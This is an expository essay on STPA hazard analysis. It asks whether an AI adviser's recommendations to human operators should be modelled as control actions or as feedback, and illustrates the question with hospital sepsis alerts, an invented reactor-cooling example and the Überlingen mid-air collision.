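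- **Follow the protocol.** At UC Davis Medical Center, an oncology nurse was sure that an alert was wrong because the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report, the nurse said that hospital rules required following the sepsis protocol anyway. Overriding it needed a physician's approval.

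Under a broad reading of "needed to use", all four alerts could be control actions. The emergency declaration in the Handbook suggests a narrower reading. Like air traffic controllers after a pilot declares an emergency, a nurse who must evaluate a patient has a duty to respond, but the nurse still decides what treatment the patient needs. Only the UC Davis protocol, as the nurse described it, specifies the treatment in advance.

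The Northern Light alert determines one of the nurse's actions, notifying the provider, but leaves the treatment to the provider. An analyst could reasonably draw it as a control action for the notification and as information for the treatment. The nurse must follow the UC Davis alert, but a physician can overrule it. The analyst therefore needs to ask who must follow an alert and which of that person's control actions it determines, not just whether it is a command.

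If the chemical plant only required operators to acknowledge the AI system's message within a minute, the decision to open the valve would still be entirely theirs. The message would be a command to the operators, though not to the shift supervisor, if they had to open the valve unless the supervisor agreed that they shouldn't.

### Does the software only relay a command?

One could object that a computer never has authority of its own. Hospital management issued the rule, so management commands the physician, and the software just passes the command on.

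The Handbook offers some support for this. A remote pilot's command to a drone may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a radio and a satellite. Leveson and Thomas see no need to show these parts in the initial diagram, which only has to show that the pilot has some way to send the command. If the alert software just passed messages along, as the satellite does, it would not be a controller either.

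But the sepsis software does more than carry a message. While management decided that every high-risk alarm must lead to a blood culture, the software decides which infants need one, using its own model of each infant's condition. Similarly, the crew arm the brake computer and engineers wrote its rules, but it determines when to brake, and the Handbook treats it as a controller. Air traffic controllers also have delegated authority, and excluding all such controllers would leave very few in any diagram.

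Carlucci and colleagues distinguish who writes a policy from the component that enforces it. In public documents about AI coding agents, they found four controllers that enforce policy: access control, a list of permitted commands, automated tests and sandboxing, which restricts where an agent can run. The documents did not specify who writes the policy each one enforces. Carlucci and colleagues count this as a gap in the published control structure, because without a controller that writes the policy, there is no feedback on how the policy drifts as small changes add up.

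The same separation makes sense in the hospital, where the management would be at the top, the software below it, and the physician below both. The management and the software make different mistakes, which call for different remedies. The management might require blood cultures for infants who should not have them, while the software might raise an alarm for the wrong infant even when the rule is sensible.

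The objection is more convincing when another person makes the decision. Scientific American reports that at a Nevada hospital, an AI system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told nurse Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter and realised that the patient's kidneys were failing, so the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them instead ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure.

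Here the command to Hart came from the charge nurse. A diagram with the software directly above Hart would leave out the only person who could have reconsidered the order before it reached the bedside. The analyst should draw the alert as a message to the charge nurse, then ask how much of the charge nurse's response the protocol had already determined.

A subtler objection is that the alarm is still feedback even though the software decides something, and even when the hospital mandates a response. In the Handbook's fan example, the controller may have to turn on the fan when the temperature is high, but the temperature signal is still feedback. Similarly, the hospital's rule that the physician must order a blood culture when the alarm sounds could be part of the physician's control algorithm, and the alarm would be the input that triggers it.

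The Handbook's tests don't rule this out. The better way to draw it probably depends on whether the sender or the receiver of the message judges that action is needed. A temperature sensor reports the temperature, and the fan's controller decides whether it is high enough to need the fan. With a mandated alarm, the software has already made that judgement and the physician only carries it out. If the hospital instead gave physicians a risk score and a rule for interpreting it, feedback would be the more accurate label.

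Analysts will still have some room to disagree. Carlucci and colleagues say that deciding what counts as a controller takes interpretation, and they expect different analysts to produce different control structures from the same sources. In their view, the methods exist to make such judgements auditable. For a mandated alert, that means recording who issued the mandate, which action it covers and who can grant an exception.

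### Advice between equals

Another objection is that much advice is neither a control action nor feedback. If a colleague from another unit suggests opening the relief valve, the suggestion is not a control action, because the colleague does not control the operator, and it is not strictly feedback, because the operator does not control the colleague. It seems to fit Leveson and Thomas's third category, other information.

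Rismani and colleagues use it in much the same way. In their guideline, they draw exchanges between collaborators as horizontal inputs and outputs, which they do not count as control actions because the exchanges do not constrain anyone's behaviour. Their diagram of how the sepsis model was developed shows the data scientist and the physician exchanging information in this way.

A horizontal arrow is therefore the most accurate choice for an AI adviser that the operator neither supervises nor answers to. Many advisers don't meet that description. If the operator configures the system, monitors it for faults and can shut it off, the system sits below the operator and the arrow for its messages points up. An analyst looking for UCAs in step 3 would pass over the message in either case, so the choice between the two arrows matters less than it might seem.

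The category is more useful when the adviser can also act on the plant. Suppose the agent can cut the reactor's heating and the operator can open the relief valve, and neither has authority over the other. Each might do nothing, expecting the other to lower the pressure. Kopeikin and colleagues treat this as "lateral coordination" and say that STAMP does not yet fully define it. They propose examining combinations of control actions. With two controllers that can each take the same two actions, there are 16 combinations of actions taken and not taken. The analyst asks when each combination would be unsafe, a question that a horizontal arrow labelled "advice" would not raise by itself.

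It also doesn't show how persuasive the advice is. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that STPA's language of control and feedback limits what it can capture about shared decisions and social influence. An operator may come to follow a trusted adviser every time, even though no rule requires it. Under the Handbook's tests this is still influence rather than control, so the habit won't appear in the diagram and the analyst has to include it in the loss scenarios.

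It can also be hard to tell whether the parties are really equal. The Nevada hospital would not comment on Hart's case, but a spokesperson described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams. That description fits an arrow pointing up or sideways. But in Hart's account, refusing to act on the alert meant refusing an order from the charge nurse. This is one nurse's recollection, and other shifts may have worked differently. An analyst could check by asking staff what happens to someone who refuses to act on an alert.

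## Do both models find the same hazards?

Both models mostly find the same hazards, as long as an analyst using the advice-as-feedback model keeps asking why the advice was missing, late or wrong. An analyst using the advice-as-command model considers that question earlier and in more detail, but the analysis is longer.

Leveson and Thomas tell beginners that mistakes about who controls whom "usually do not have a significant impact" on the results. Suppose an analyst draws control action X as feedback. When looking for UCAs, the analyst will not consider how a missing or delayed X might lead to a hazard. But the analyst examines feedback problems in the next step, where Leveson and Thomas expect the same scenarios to turn up.

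Their argument covers only missing and delayed messages. Advice can also be wrong, or disappear before the operator has acted on it. They also assume that analysts look as closely at a source of feedback as at a controller.

### A reactor that is heating up

This example and its numbers are invented. The chemical plant's reactor is at 170 °C, and its temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute. At 190 °C the reaction runs away, meaning it produces heat faster than the plant can remove it. Opening a cooling valve prevents this, but the cooling takes 3 minutes to act, and the operator needs 2 minutes to read a message and respond.

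The temperature will take 10 minutes to rise the remaining 20 °C to runaway. If the cooling takes 3 minutes to act, the operator must open the valve by minute 7, when the reactor is at 184 °C. If the operator takes 2 minutes to respond, the advice must arrive by minute 5, before the reactor passes 180 °C. These limits leave no margin, and the heating in a real reactor would probably speed up, so a designer would set earlier limits.

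The five-minute limit also depends on how fast the reactor heats up. If the temperature rises by *r* °C a minute, the advice must appear by the time the reactor reaches 190 − 5*r* °C. At 3 °C a minute that is 175 °C. At 4 °C a minute it is 170 °C, so the advice would be due immediately.

The AI adviser reads the reactor's temperature and the position of the cooling valve. It displays "Open the cooling valve" until it calculates that the danger is over. The operator also has an ordinary temperature display. The analysis covers two hazards: the reactor reaching 190 °C, and the reactor being cooled below 150 °C, where unreacted material builds up and could later react all at once.

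### Starting from the operator

In the advice-as-feedback model, the analyst begins with the operator's control action, which is opening the cooling valve. It has four UCAs:

- The operator does not open the valve while the reactor is above 170 °C and heating up.
- The operator opens the valve while the reactor is below 150 °C.
- The operator opens the valve more than 7 minutes after the reactor passes 170 °C, with the temperature rising by 2 °C a minute.
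- The operator closes the valve again while the reactor is still above 170 °C.

The advice first comes up in step 4, when the analyst asks why each unsafe control action might happen. The operator may leave the valve closed because no advice appeared or the adviser displayed "No action needed". The operator may open it too late because the advice came at minute 6. The operator may cool a reactor that is already too cold because the advice was mistaken.

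These scenarios are still incomplete. Leveson and Thomas require any scenario involving inadequate feedback to explain why the feedback was inadequate, since engineers can't prevent a problem without knowing its causes. Their aircraft example starts with a draft scenario, marked as unfinished, in which the brake computer receives no sign of touchdown. They then add possible causes, such as failed switches, a crosswind landing that produces conflicting signals, and a delay from filtering the wheel-speed data. An analyst who writes only "The advice did not appear" has likewise not finished step 4.

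### Starting from the adviser

In the advice-as-command model, the operator's four UCAs remain, and the adviser gets its own. The analyst can turn each one round to obtain a constraint on the adviser:

| Way of being unsafe | The adviser's UCA | Constraint on the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | It does not advise opening the valve while the reactor is above 170 °C and heating up | It must advise opening the valve in these conditions |
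| Provided | It advises opening the valve while the reactor is below 150 °C | It must not advise cooling below 150 °C |
| Too late | It advises opening the valve more than 5 minutes after the reactor passes 170 °C, with the temperature rising by 2 °C a minute | It must give the advice within 5 minutes |
| Stopped too soon | It withdraws the advice while the valve is still closed and the reactor is heating up | It must keep displaying the advice until the valve is open and the temperature is falling |

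If the advice specifies how far to open the valve, the second row must also cover wrong amounts. Advice to open it halfway would be unsafe if only full flow could stop the temperature from rising.

Each of these UCAs needs its own loss scenarios. For the late advice, suppose the adviser averages the temperature over the last four minutes to smooth out noise, and gives its advice when the average reaches 178 °C, just below the 180 °C limit. When the temperature is rising steadily, a four-minute average lags two minutes behind. By the time it reaches 178 °C, the reactor is at 182 °C and six minutes have passed. The operator responds by minute 8 and the cooling acts at minute 11, a minute after the runaway.

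No component in this scenario has failed. The adviser works as its designers specified, so the remedy is to change the specification. With this average, 176 °C is the highest threshold that would meet the limit.

### The two analyses side by side

| Problem | Advice as feedback | Advice as a command |
|---|---|---|
| No advice appears | A reason why the operator does not open the valve | A UCA by the adviser |
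| The advice is late | A reason why the operator opens the valve too late | A UCA by the adviser |
| The adviser recommends cooling a cold reactor | A reason why the operator opens the valve at the wrong time | A UCA by the adviser |
| The adviser withdraws its advice too soon | A reason why the operator does not open the valve, if the analyst considers how long the advice lasted | A UCA by the adviser |
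| The adviser sends the right advice but the screen is off | Feedback that the operator does not receive | A control action that does not reach the operator |
| The operator sees the right advice and does nothing | An unsafe decision by the operator | An unsafe decision by the operator, and also a controlled process that does not respond |
| The valve jams | The operator's control action has no effect | The same |

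Every problem fits in both columns, so at this level of detail the example supports Leveson and Thomas. The adviser's UCAs can't replace the operator's, because the jammed valve in the last row belongs to the loop between the operator and the reactor. It would be just as dangerous if the plant had no adviser.

The two models can also produce the same constraints. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) suggests templates for turning scenarios into solutions, including one for stating what feedback must do and when. An analyst could fill it in as "Advice to open the cooling valve must appear within 5 minutes of the reactor passing 170 °C," which is the same constraint that came from the adviser's UCA.

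The analyst derives this constraint in step 3, by inverting a UCA, if the adviser is modelled as a controller. If the advice is modelled as feedback, the constraint is one of several possible solutions to a scenario in step 4, and the analyst might instead propose a separate alarm or a valve that opens automatically. The feedback model leaves more freedom in the design, but the adviser could end up with no timing requirement.

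### Why did the adviser get it wrong?

The models differ more in how an analyst using them would explain the adviser's mistakes. Thomas lists six places to look for the cause of a controller's UCA. The table below applies these to missing or late advice in the reactor example and compares them with the causes of bad feedback listed in Leveson and Thomas's Handbook and in Thomas's slides.

| Part of the adviser | Possible cause | Would the lists of feedback problems suggest it? |
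|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | The adviser must also keep production up, so it holds back advice that would slow the reaction | No |
| Decision-making | It waits for a four-minute average to reach 178 °C | Yes, as a delay caused by filtering |
| Process model | It has the valve recorded as open, because the operator opened it earlier in the shift | Not directly |
| Interpretation of inputs | It treats a fast rise in temperature as a faulty reading and discards it | Partly, as an inadequate response by a sensor |
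| Current state or mode | After a restart, it needs ten minutes of data before it can give advice | Yes, as feedback missing after a reset |
| Inputs | Its thermometer reads too low | Yes, as an inaccurate measurement |

The lists of feedback problems would probably lead an analyst to the averaging, the restart and the thermometer. They are less helpful with the production goal and the mistaken record of the valve, because a simple sensor has no goals and keeps no record of other equipment. An analyst who knew the adviser well might still think of both, but a diagram showing the adviser as a source of feedback would not suggest either.

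Tracing feedback carefully can uncover serious design flaws. Thomas uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to switch off the descent engines when it landed. Sensors in the footpads, working as specified, detected vibration as the legs unfolded during the descent and sent a brief touchdown signal. The software switched off the engines, and the lander fell and hit the surface at about 80 km/h.

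To find this flaw, Thomas begins with a scenario in which the feedback indicates touchdown while the lander is still in the air. If the sensor has not failed, the vibration must have exceeded the sensor's threshold. The analyst asks engineers what could shake the footpads in the air, and they can point to the legs unfolding. This analysis does not require treating the sensor as a controller.

That reasoning works because the sensor follows a simple rule, which the analyst can trace backwards from the signal to its cause. An AI adviser may combine dozens of readings in a way that no short rule can describe, so asking which inputs would make it stay silent could produce too many answers to manage. Questions about its goals and its process model give the analyst another way to look for causes. In the Veterans Affairs study, for example, Thomas and colleagues explained a missing alert by a process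 model in which the software always had enough computing power.

A careful analyst using the advice-as-feedback model could still find the same hazards. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to examine the possible sources of information, including other controllers. If the analyst discovers that the adviser makes its own decisions, the analyst can add it to the diagram as a controller and return to step 3. Thomas's process requires a similar step. If an unsafe input to one controller turns out to be another controller's UCA, the analyst must record that UCA in step 3 and analyse it in the same way. But this rule applies only once the analyst has recognised the adviser as a controller.

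The analyst could also stop too early. Suppose the temperature display correctly shows 176 °C and rising, while the adviser displays "No action needed". The operator trusts the adviser and leaves the valve closed. In Thomas's scheme this is a problem with the operator's behaviour, because one of the inputs was correct. The analyst records the conflicting message as a reason for the decision and stops at the boundary of the operator. To explain the message, the analyst needs a separate scenario about inadequate information. Thomas says to add this "if needed", and it nearly always will be needed with an AI adviser.

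### Advice that disappears too soon

Suppose the adviser displays its message at minute 1. At minute 2 the measured temperature dips briefly, and the message disappears. The operator, who has just started reading, assumes the danger has passed. The temperature keeps rising and the message returns at minute 6, too late to prevent the runaway.

In the advice-as-command model, the analyst has to consider this case, because "stopped too soon" is one of the four types of UCA. Leveson and Thomas's argument about mislabelled arrows doesn't clearly cover it. The first message arrived four minutes before the deadline, so it was neither missing nor delayed. The Handbook's lists of feedback problems include inadequate feedback and feedback that a controller does not receive. An analyst could count withdrawn advice as inadequate, but nothing in the lists specifically prompts the analyst to ask how long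 a message lasted.

Thomas's newer process fills this gap because its checks on feedback include duration. An analyst who follows it should find the withdrawn advice whether the model shows advice as a control action or feedback. The analyst should also find the opposite problem, in which the message stays on the screen after the reactor has cooled and the operator keeps cooling the reactor to below 150 °C.

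How the adviser withdraws its advice also matters. A message that stays on the screen until the adviser removes it has a duration, so the fourth type of UCA applies. If the adviser instead sends "Open the cooling valve" once and later sends "Cancel", as an agent that writes free text might, the analyst should treat these as two separate control actions. Withdrawing the advice too soon then means sending "Cancel" too early. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about a brake computer with separate start and stop commands, and they note that the analysis covers the same problems either way. An analyst who treats the advice as feedback must also examine the cancellation as a separate message.

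### If the operator is expected to check

Advice to cool a cold reactor can be hazardous even if the operator is expected to check the temperature before touching the valve. Leveson and Thomas apply similar reasoning in their brake example. The Autobrake's failure to brake after landing stays on the list of UCAs even though the crew can brake by hand through an independent system. In the worst case, a safeguard may not work or may not be enough for the situation. Engineers would also want the Autobrake to brake properly even if the backup were reliable.

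The same rule keeps the bad recommendation on the adviser's list of UCAs. The analyst doesn't have to show that the operator would follow it, or estimate how often that would happen. The adviser must not recommend cooling below 150 °C, whatever checks the operator is supposed to make.

In the advice-as-feedback model, the worst-case rule keeps the operator's UCA, opening the valve while the reactor is too cold, in the analysis. The bad recommendation is only one possible cause, so the analyst has to write a scenario in which the operator follows it. A reviewer may object that a trained operator would never do that. A careful analyst will keep the scenario because STPA covers how a UCA could happen, not how likely it is. But reviewers can probably dismiss a cause more easily than a UCA.

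Writing that scenario is useful, however, because the analyst has to explain why the check did not work. The operator's display and the adviser may use the same thermometer, so comparing them would not reveal that it is faulty. Or the adviser may have been right so often that the operator has stopped checking the display. An analyst who only lists the bad recommendation as the adviser's UCA could miss these weaknesses.

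Checking the advice also takes time. The operator's two minutes in the example cover only reading the message and responding to it. If looking at a second instrument takes another minute, the advice must arrive by minute 4 instead of minute 5, when the reactor is at 178 °C. A plant that relies on operators to check the advice should allow time for the check when it sets the deadline.

### What the command model costs

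Thomas combines the four types of UCA with the four classes of loss scenario to produce a table of 16 scenario templates. In the reactor example, the operator's control action has one table, and treating the advice as a command adds another, for a total of 32 templates. An adviser with 50 different recommendations would add 800 templates. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with broad control actions and adding detail later, so analysts can reduce this number by grouping similar recommendations.

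Many of the extra scenarios will be repetitive. The adviser's table has templates for advice that does not reach the operator and for an operator who does not act on it. Both problems already appear in the scenarios for the operator's own UCAs. The templates about the adviser's reasoning and inputs are more likely to produce new scenarios.

Leveson and Thomas avoid some of this repetition. When an unsafe command from one controller leads to another controller's UCA, they treat the command as already covered by the first controller's UCAs. The analyst can write "the operator follows unsafe advice to cool the reactor" and refer to the adviser's entry for the reasons behind the advice.

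The analyst may stop thinking about the operator at that point. The adviser's entry covers why the advice was wrong, but not why the operator had no other way of knowing. If the adviser is silent but the operator checks the temperature display every five minutes, at least one check will fall within the first five minutes of the rise, while there is still time to open the valve. If the operator checks every ten minutes, the first check might not come until minute 9, when the reactor is at 188 °C. A rule requiring a check every five minutes could therefore prevent the runaway even if the adviser failed completely. An analyst is more likely to find that rule by starting from what the operator needs to know.

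Leveson and Thomas warn that a controller may assume a default value when feedback does not arrive. An operator who usually gets advice promptly may take a blank screen to mean that the reactor is safe. The adviser's failure to advise is a UCA, but the operator's error is a mistaken belief, which the plant might correct by displaying when the adviser last checked the reactor.

As a precaution, an analyst using the advice-as-command model can work through the operator's UCAs with the adviser switched off, and then again with the adviser contradicting the temperature display. This adds still more work, but it keeps the operator's other sources of information in the analysis.

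### Evidence from experiments

No published experiment appears to isolate the choice between these two models. The closest evidence concerns differences between whole control structures, analysts or methods.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT listed UCAs for an automatic emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand, with each control structure drawn at three levels of complexity. The simplest diagrams had 5 control actions in total, the intermediate ones 19 and the most complex 30. Neither the number of correct UCAs per control action nor the proportion that were correct differed significantly between the levels. ChatGPT listed on average a third of a UCA more per control action for the most complex diagrams than for the simplest, but the simplest had so few control actions that the uncertainty ranged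 from about two fewer to almost three more.

If the number of UCAs per control action stays roughly constant, giving an adviser its own control actions will lengthen the list of UCAs roughly in proportion. But the experiment is only weak evidence on whether the two models find the same hazards. It varied the complexity of the diagrams but didn't compare the same message drawn as a control action and as feedback. It also stopped at the UCAs, before the loss scenarios, where Leveson and Thomas expect the missing results to reappear. The experiment used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current language models or human analysts might perform differently.

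*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), a paper on software that reconfigures itself while running, seems to contradict the Handbook. It reports that control structures vary with the analyst's perspective and that the control structure has "a significant impact on the outcome" of STPA. This observation comes from applying the method, and the paper leaves a study with several independent analysts to future work. Carlucci and colleagues also expect the hazards found to vary with the diagrams, and describe their own results as one defensible application of the method.

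These views are compatible with the Handbook's claim because they concern the whole control structure, not a single mislabelled arrow. Leaving the adviser out of the diagram would probably do much more harm than drawing its message as the wrong kind of arrow, since even a mislabelled arrow gives the analyst a reason to ask what happens when the message is wrong.

Comparisons between methods don't answer this question either. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack and Read compared STPA with three other methods on a hypothetical system. STPA had the highest hit rate against a benchmark analysis and the second lowest rate of false alarms. But a different analyst applied each method, so part of the difference may have come from the analysts.

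Thomas's experience with the formal scenario process is more relevant to the Handbook's claim. Thomas reports that in every application, including projects on aircraft, cars and nuclear plants, the process revealed critical scenarios or causes that people had overlooked. Thomas also found that the results depended less on who did the analysis. These were projects, not controlled experiments, but they suggest that less structured analyses can miss important scenarios. An analyst who draws advice as feedback relies on step 4 to find the adviser's mistakes, so the quality of that step matters more.

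A direct test would give comparable groups of analysts the same system description and one of two diagrams that differ only in the adviser's arrow. Researchers would need to compare the finished scenarios and constraints, because the advice-as-feedback model has fewer UCAs by design. They should also count faults in the adviser's reasoning separately from gaps in the operator's other information. If analysts using one model tend to miss the first kind of problem and those using the other tend to miss the second, the totals could be equal even though the groups found different problems.

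## How does the control loop change if the adviser is a controller?

A controller needs a way to give commands and, to complete the loop, feedback on what became of them. Designers who thought of an adviser's messages as mere advice may have left out that feedback. The operator's position also changes, because they now receive commands but still decide what to do about them.

### Four places for the adviser

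Besides placing the adviser below, above or beside the operator, an analyst can put both in one box, as a joint controller. Each placement makes some problems easy to see and others easy to miss:

| Place | How the message "open the valve" travels | Easy to see | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the operator | Up, as feedback | Who supervises the adviser, and what else the operator relies on | The adviser's goals and reasoning |
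| Above the operator | Down, as a control action | Whether the adviser finds out what happened to its instruction | The operator's other sources of information |
| Beside the operator | Across, as other information | Actions that each leaves to the other | How far one of them leads in practice |
| In the same box | Inside the box, so no arrow appears | What the pair does to the plant | Disagreement between the two |

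The joint controller has the least support in the literature. Leveson came close to describing it in 2004 by separating automation that only assists human decisions from automation that issues the commands itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between people who control a process through an automated controller and people who remain the controller themselves but use "AI augmentation in the controller". But the paper leaves AI-augmented human controllers out of its detailed analysis, so it gives no method for analysing them.

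Drawing the operator and the adviser as one box is still useful early in a project. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas group two or three pilots as one "flight crew" to keep the first diagram uncluttered. With a joint box, an analyst can also write "The operator and adviser do not open the cooling valve while the reactor is heating up" before anyone has settled who does what.

Later, however, the analyst should show the operator and adviser separately. Leveson notes that people who work with automated controllers need a model of how the automation behaves as well as a model of the process. Many of them don't understand the automation, and investigators have linked this to many major accidents. If the operator and adviser share one box and one process model, the analyst has nowhere to record that the operator misunderstands the adviser.

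### What feedback does the adviser need?

If the adviser sits above the operator, it needs the answers to four questions about each instruction:

- Did the operator receive it?
- Did the operator accept it?
- Did the operator carry it out?
- Did it have the intended effect?

The adviser in the reactor example reads only the valve position and the temperature, which answer only the last two questions. If the valve stays closed, the adviser can't tell whether the operator missed the message, is still reading it or has refused. A missed message calls for a louder alarm or another person, whereas a refusal calls for a different recommendation, or at least asking for the operator's reason. The operator may have refused because a fitter is working on the cooling line, in which case repeating "Open the cooling valve" every ten seconds will only distract the operator.

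An acknowledgement also saves time. Suppose a second operator can step in but needs the same two minutes to respond, and so must be alerted by minute 5. An adviser that can only watch the valve has to wait two minutes before concluding that the first operator has not acted, so its first message must appear by minute 3, at 176 °C. If the first operator has to press a button within half a minute of seeing a message, the first message can wait until minute 4½, at 179 °C. The button saves time only when the operator misses the message, because an operator can also press it and then do nothing.

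Kopeikin and colleagues distinguish three ways for controllers to keep track of each other: messages, observation and, when they exchange nothing, prediction. The button sends the adviser a message, and the valve position is something it can observe. An adviser with neither has to predict what the operator will do. In their generic diagram of collaborative control, each controller has a model of its collaborators as well as a model of the process. The adviser's model of the operator could include whether the operator is at the desk, is busy with another alarm or has already declined the advice.

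Feedback on the effect can mislead an adviser that doesn't allow for delays. Leveson describes two kinds of delay. If the process or the person responds slowly, the controller must predict the need for a command before it arises. If the feedback is slow, the controller must predict when an earlier command will have taken effect. In the reactor example, cooling takes three minutes to act. The temperature would still be rising a minute after the operator opened the valve, and an adviser that ignored the delay might call for more cooling than the reactor needs. The temperature could then fall below 150 °C even if the operator followed every instruction.

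The operator is still a controller and may be right to refuse the advice, so the analyst should keep the operator's mental model and decision-making in the diagram.

When the operator is the adviser's controlled process, the analysis still needs scenarios about the operator's decisions, because "the operator did not respond" does not explain why. Work on human factors can help analysts write them. Megan France's 2017 extension of STPA modelled how operators interact with the systems they control (Harrington, 2025). Harrington's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* adds guidance for the levels above the operator, such as managers, with templates that help analysts without human factors training write scenarios about people's decisions.

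### Two instructions to one pilot

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. The Tupolev crew had received opposite instructions from the ground and from TCAS.

Ladkin (2004) reports in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System* that both aircraft were flying at a nominal 36,000 feet under Zürich's control. The controller on duty was covering two workstations some metres apart while colleagues were on a break, and noticed late that the aircraft were converging. Controllers in Karlsruhe had also noticed, but the direct line to Zürich was down for maintenance, as was Zürich's automatic warning system.

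The last half-minute went roughly as follows, combining Ladkin's account with that of Learmount, who reported on the flight recorder data for FlightGlobal:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend. At almost the same moment, TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft descend. |
| 7 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev, more urgently, and gives the wrong direction for the other aircraft. |
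| 14 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 23 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" to the controller. |
| 28 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 34 | The aircraft collide. |

Either the controller or TCAS could have prevented the collision if it had been the only source of instructions. TCAS had coordinated its two instructions so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend. Ladkin notes that if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 600 feet beneath it by following the controller. The hazard came from combining the controller's instruction to one aircraft with the TCAS instruction to the other. An analyst who examined each command separately could miss this hazard, which is why Kopeikin and colleagues look for unsafe combinations.

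The controller's loop was missing two kinds of feedback. The Tupolev's crew began to descend within seconds, but according to Learmount they did not acknowledge the instruction until the controller had repeated it. Their silence may well be why he repeated it. The repetition did harm because he said the other aircraft, a Boeing, was ahead and to the right of the Tupolev, when it was to the left. The Tupolev's commander could see the Boeing's lights and concluded that there was a third aircraft, which TCAS was not showing.

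The controller also did not know about the TCAS instructions for the first 23 seconds. Under the procedures, controllers are no longer responsible for separating aircraft that are responding to an RA, and may only give them information. In STPA terms, an RA changes the controller's messages from control actions into other information. But this controller learned of the change only 11 seconds before the collision, and had kept issuing commands in the meantime. Ladkin suggests that aircraft could report an RA to the ground automatically.

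An adviser can receive all the feedback it needs and still have no rule for acting on it. TCAS had better feedback than the controller but did not prevent the collision. It can reverse an RA if the aircraft's movements show that the first one is not working. Here the two aircraft descended together at almost exactly the same altitude while closing at about 700 knots, but the conditions for a reversal were not met. Ladkin concludes that those conditions were faulty.

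The crew also disagreed. On the cockpit recording, someone points out that TCAS is calling for a climb, and someone else replies that the controller is guiding them down. An analyst who modelled the crew as a single box could not have represented this exchange. Ladkin divides the crew into two roles, which different people held on the Tupolev: the commander, who decides on the manoeuvre, and the pilot flying, who carries it out.

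### Which instruction takes priority?

The rules in force at the time did not settle whether the Tupolev's crew should follow TCAS or the controller. Ladkin lists the guidance that applied to them, including:

- Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, advised pilots always to follow an RA.
- The Tupolev's operations manual treated looking out and following air traffic control as the main ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid.
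- German guidance allowed pilots not to follow an RA if they could see the other aircraft and judged that they did not need to change course.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left the final decision to the aircraft's commander.

An analyst working from Eurocontrol's advice would have drawn TCAS above the ground controller, and one working from the Tupolev's manual would have drawn it below. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticised this confusion and found that ambiguous ICAO rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret the procedures differently. In a passage the article quotes, they say the design of TCAS allows only one response to an RA, which is to follow it, even against instructions from the ground.

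They recommended making this mandatory. ICAO has since changed its procedures to require pilots to follow an RA even if it conflicts with an air traffic control instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. TCAS therefore ranks above the ground controller for the escape manoeuvre while the RA lasts.

Ladkin had objected to the recommendation. Researchers had proved the TCAS algorithms correct for encounters between two aircraft, but not for all encounters between three, and knew that the algorithms fail for some larger groups. Ladkin also argued that a rational pilot in the Tupolev commander's position could have chosen to descend. The controller's message implied an unseen aircraft at the same height or above, so climbing looked dangerous. The crew could see the Boeing and might hope to avoid it by eye. Ladkin does not claim that the commander reasoned like this. The third aircraft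 did not exist, but in another incident a controller might see an aircraft that TCAS does not detect.

A priority rule determines which command the pilot follows, but the overridden command may still contain useful information. For example, "Descend, there is traffic above you" contains both a command and a report, and a pilot who disregards the command may still need the report. The rule alone also doesn't ensure that the air traffic controller knows an RA exists. A plant where an AI adviser and a shift supervisor can both instruct the operator would need a similar rule, and a display that shows the supervisor what the adviser has just told the operator to do.

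### When the operator also controls the adviser

Many operators can configure their adviser or switch it off. If the adviser also instructs the operator, each has some control over the other, so the analyst can't draw every controller above what it controls. The brake computer is also both a controller and controlled, but it sits in the middle of a chain and doesn't control the component that controls it.

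One solution is to draw a separate loop for each task:

| | Supervising the adviser | Cooling the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The operator | The adviser |
| Controlled process | The adviser | The operator, who in turn controls the reactor |
| Control actions | Set the alert temperature; switch the adviser on or off | "Open the cooling valve" |
| Feedback | Faults, operating mode, time of the last check | Acknowledgement or refusal, valve position, temperature |

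The operator now appears twice, in two roles, and each loop has a clear top and bottom. This works best when different people fill the roles or when the tasks happen at different times. If an engineer sets the alert temperature before the plant starts up and the operators can't change it, the circle becomes a chain from the engineer to the adviser to the operator.

Treating the two loops separately works less well if an action in one affects the other during the same emergency. Suppose the operator disagrees with "Open the cooling valve" and switches the adviser off to stop the alarm. This refuses the advice in the cooling loop, but it is also a command in the supervising loop, and the adviser will stay silent if the reactor heats up faster ten minutes later. The analyst should record "The operator switches off the adviser while the reactor is above 170 °C and heating up" as a UCA, and might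 propose a separate button for declining one piece of advice. That button would need careful design too, since the sepsis alert buttons at UCLA Health both answer the alert and silence it for hours, so each press belongs to both loops.

The loops can also interact more slowly, through the adviser's settings. After a week of unnecessary alerts, the operator raises the alert temperature to 184 °C. The adviser then works as configured, but its advice arrives at minute 7, two minutes after the deadline. The late advice is the adviser's UCA, but the operator's decision the week before caused it. An analyst who kept the two diagrams separate could blame the adviser's design and overlook why the operator changed the setting.

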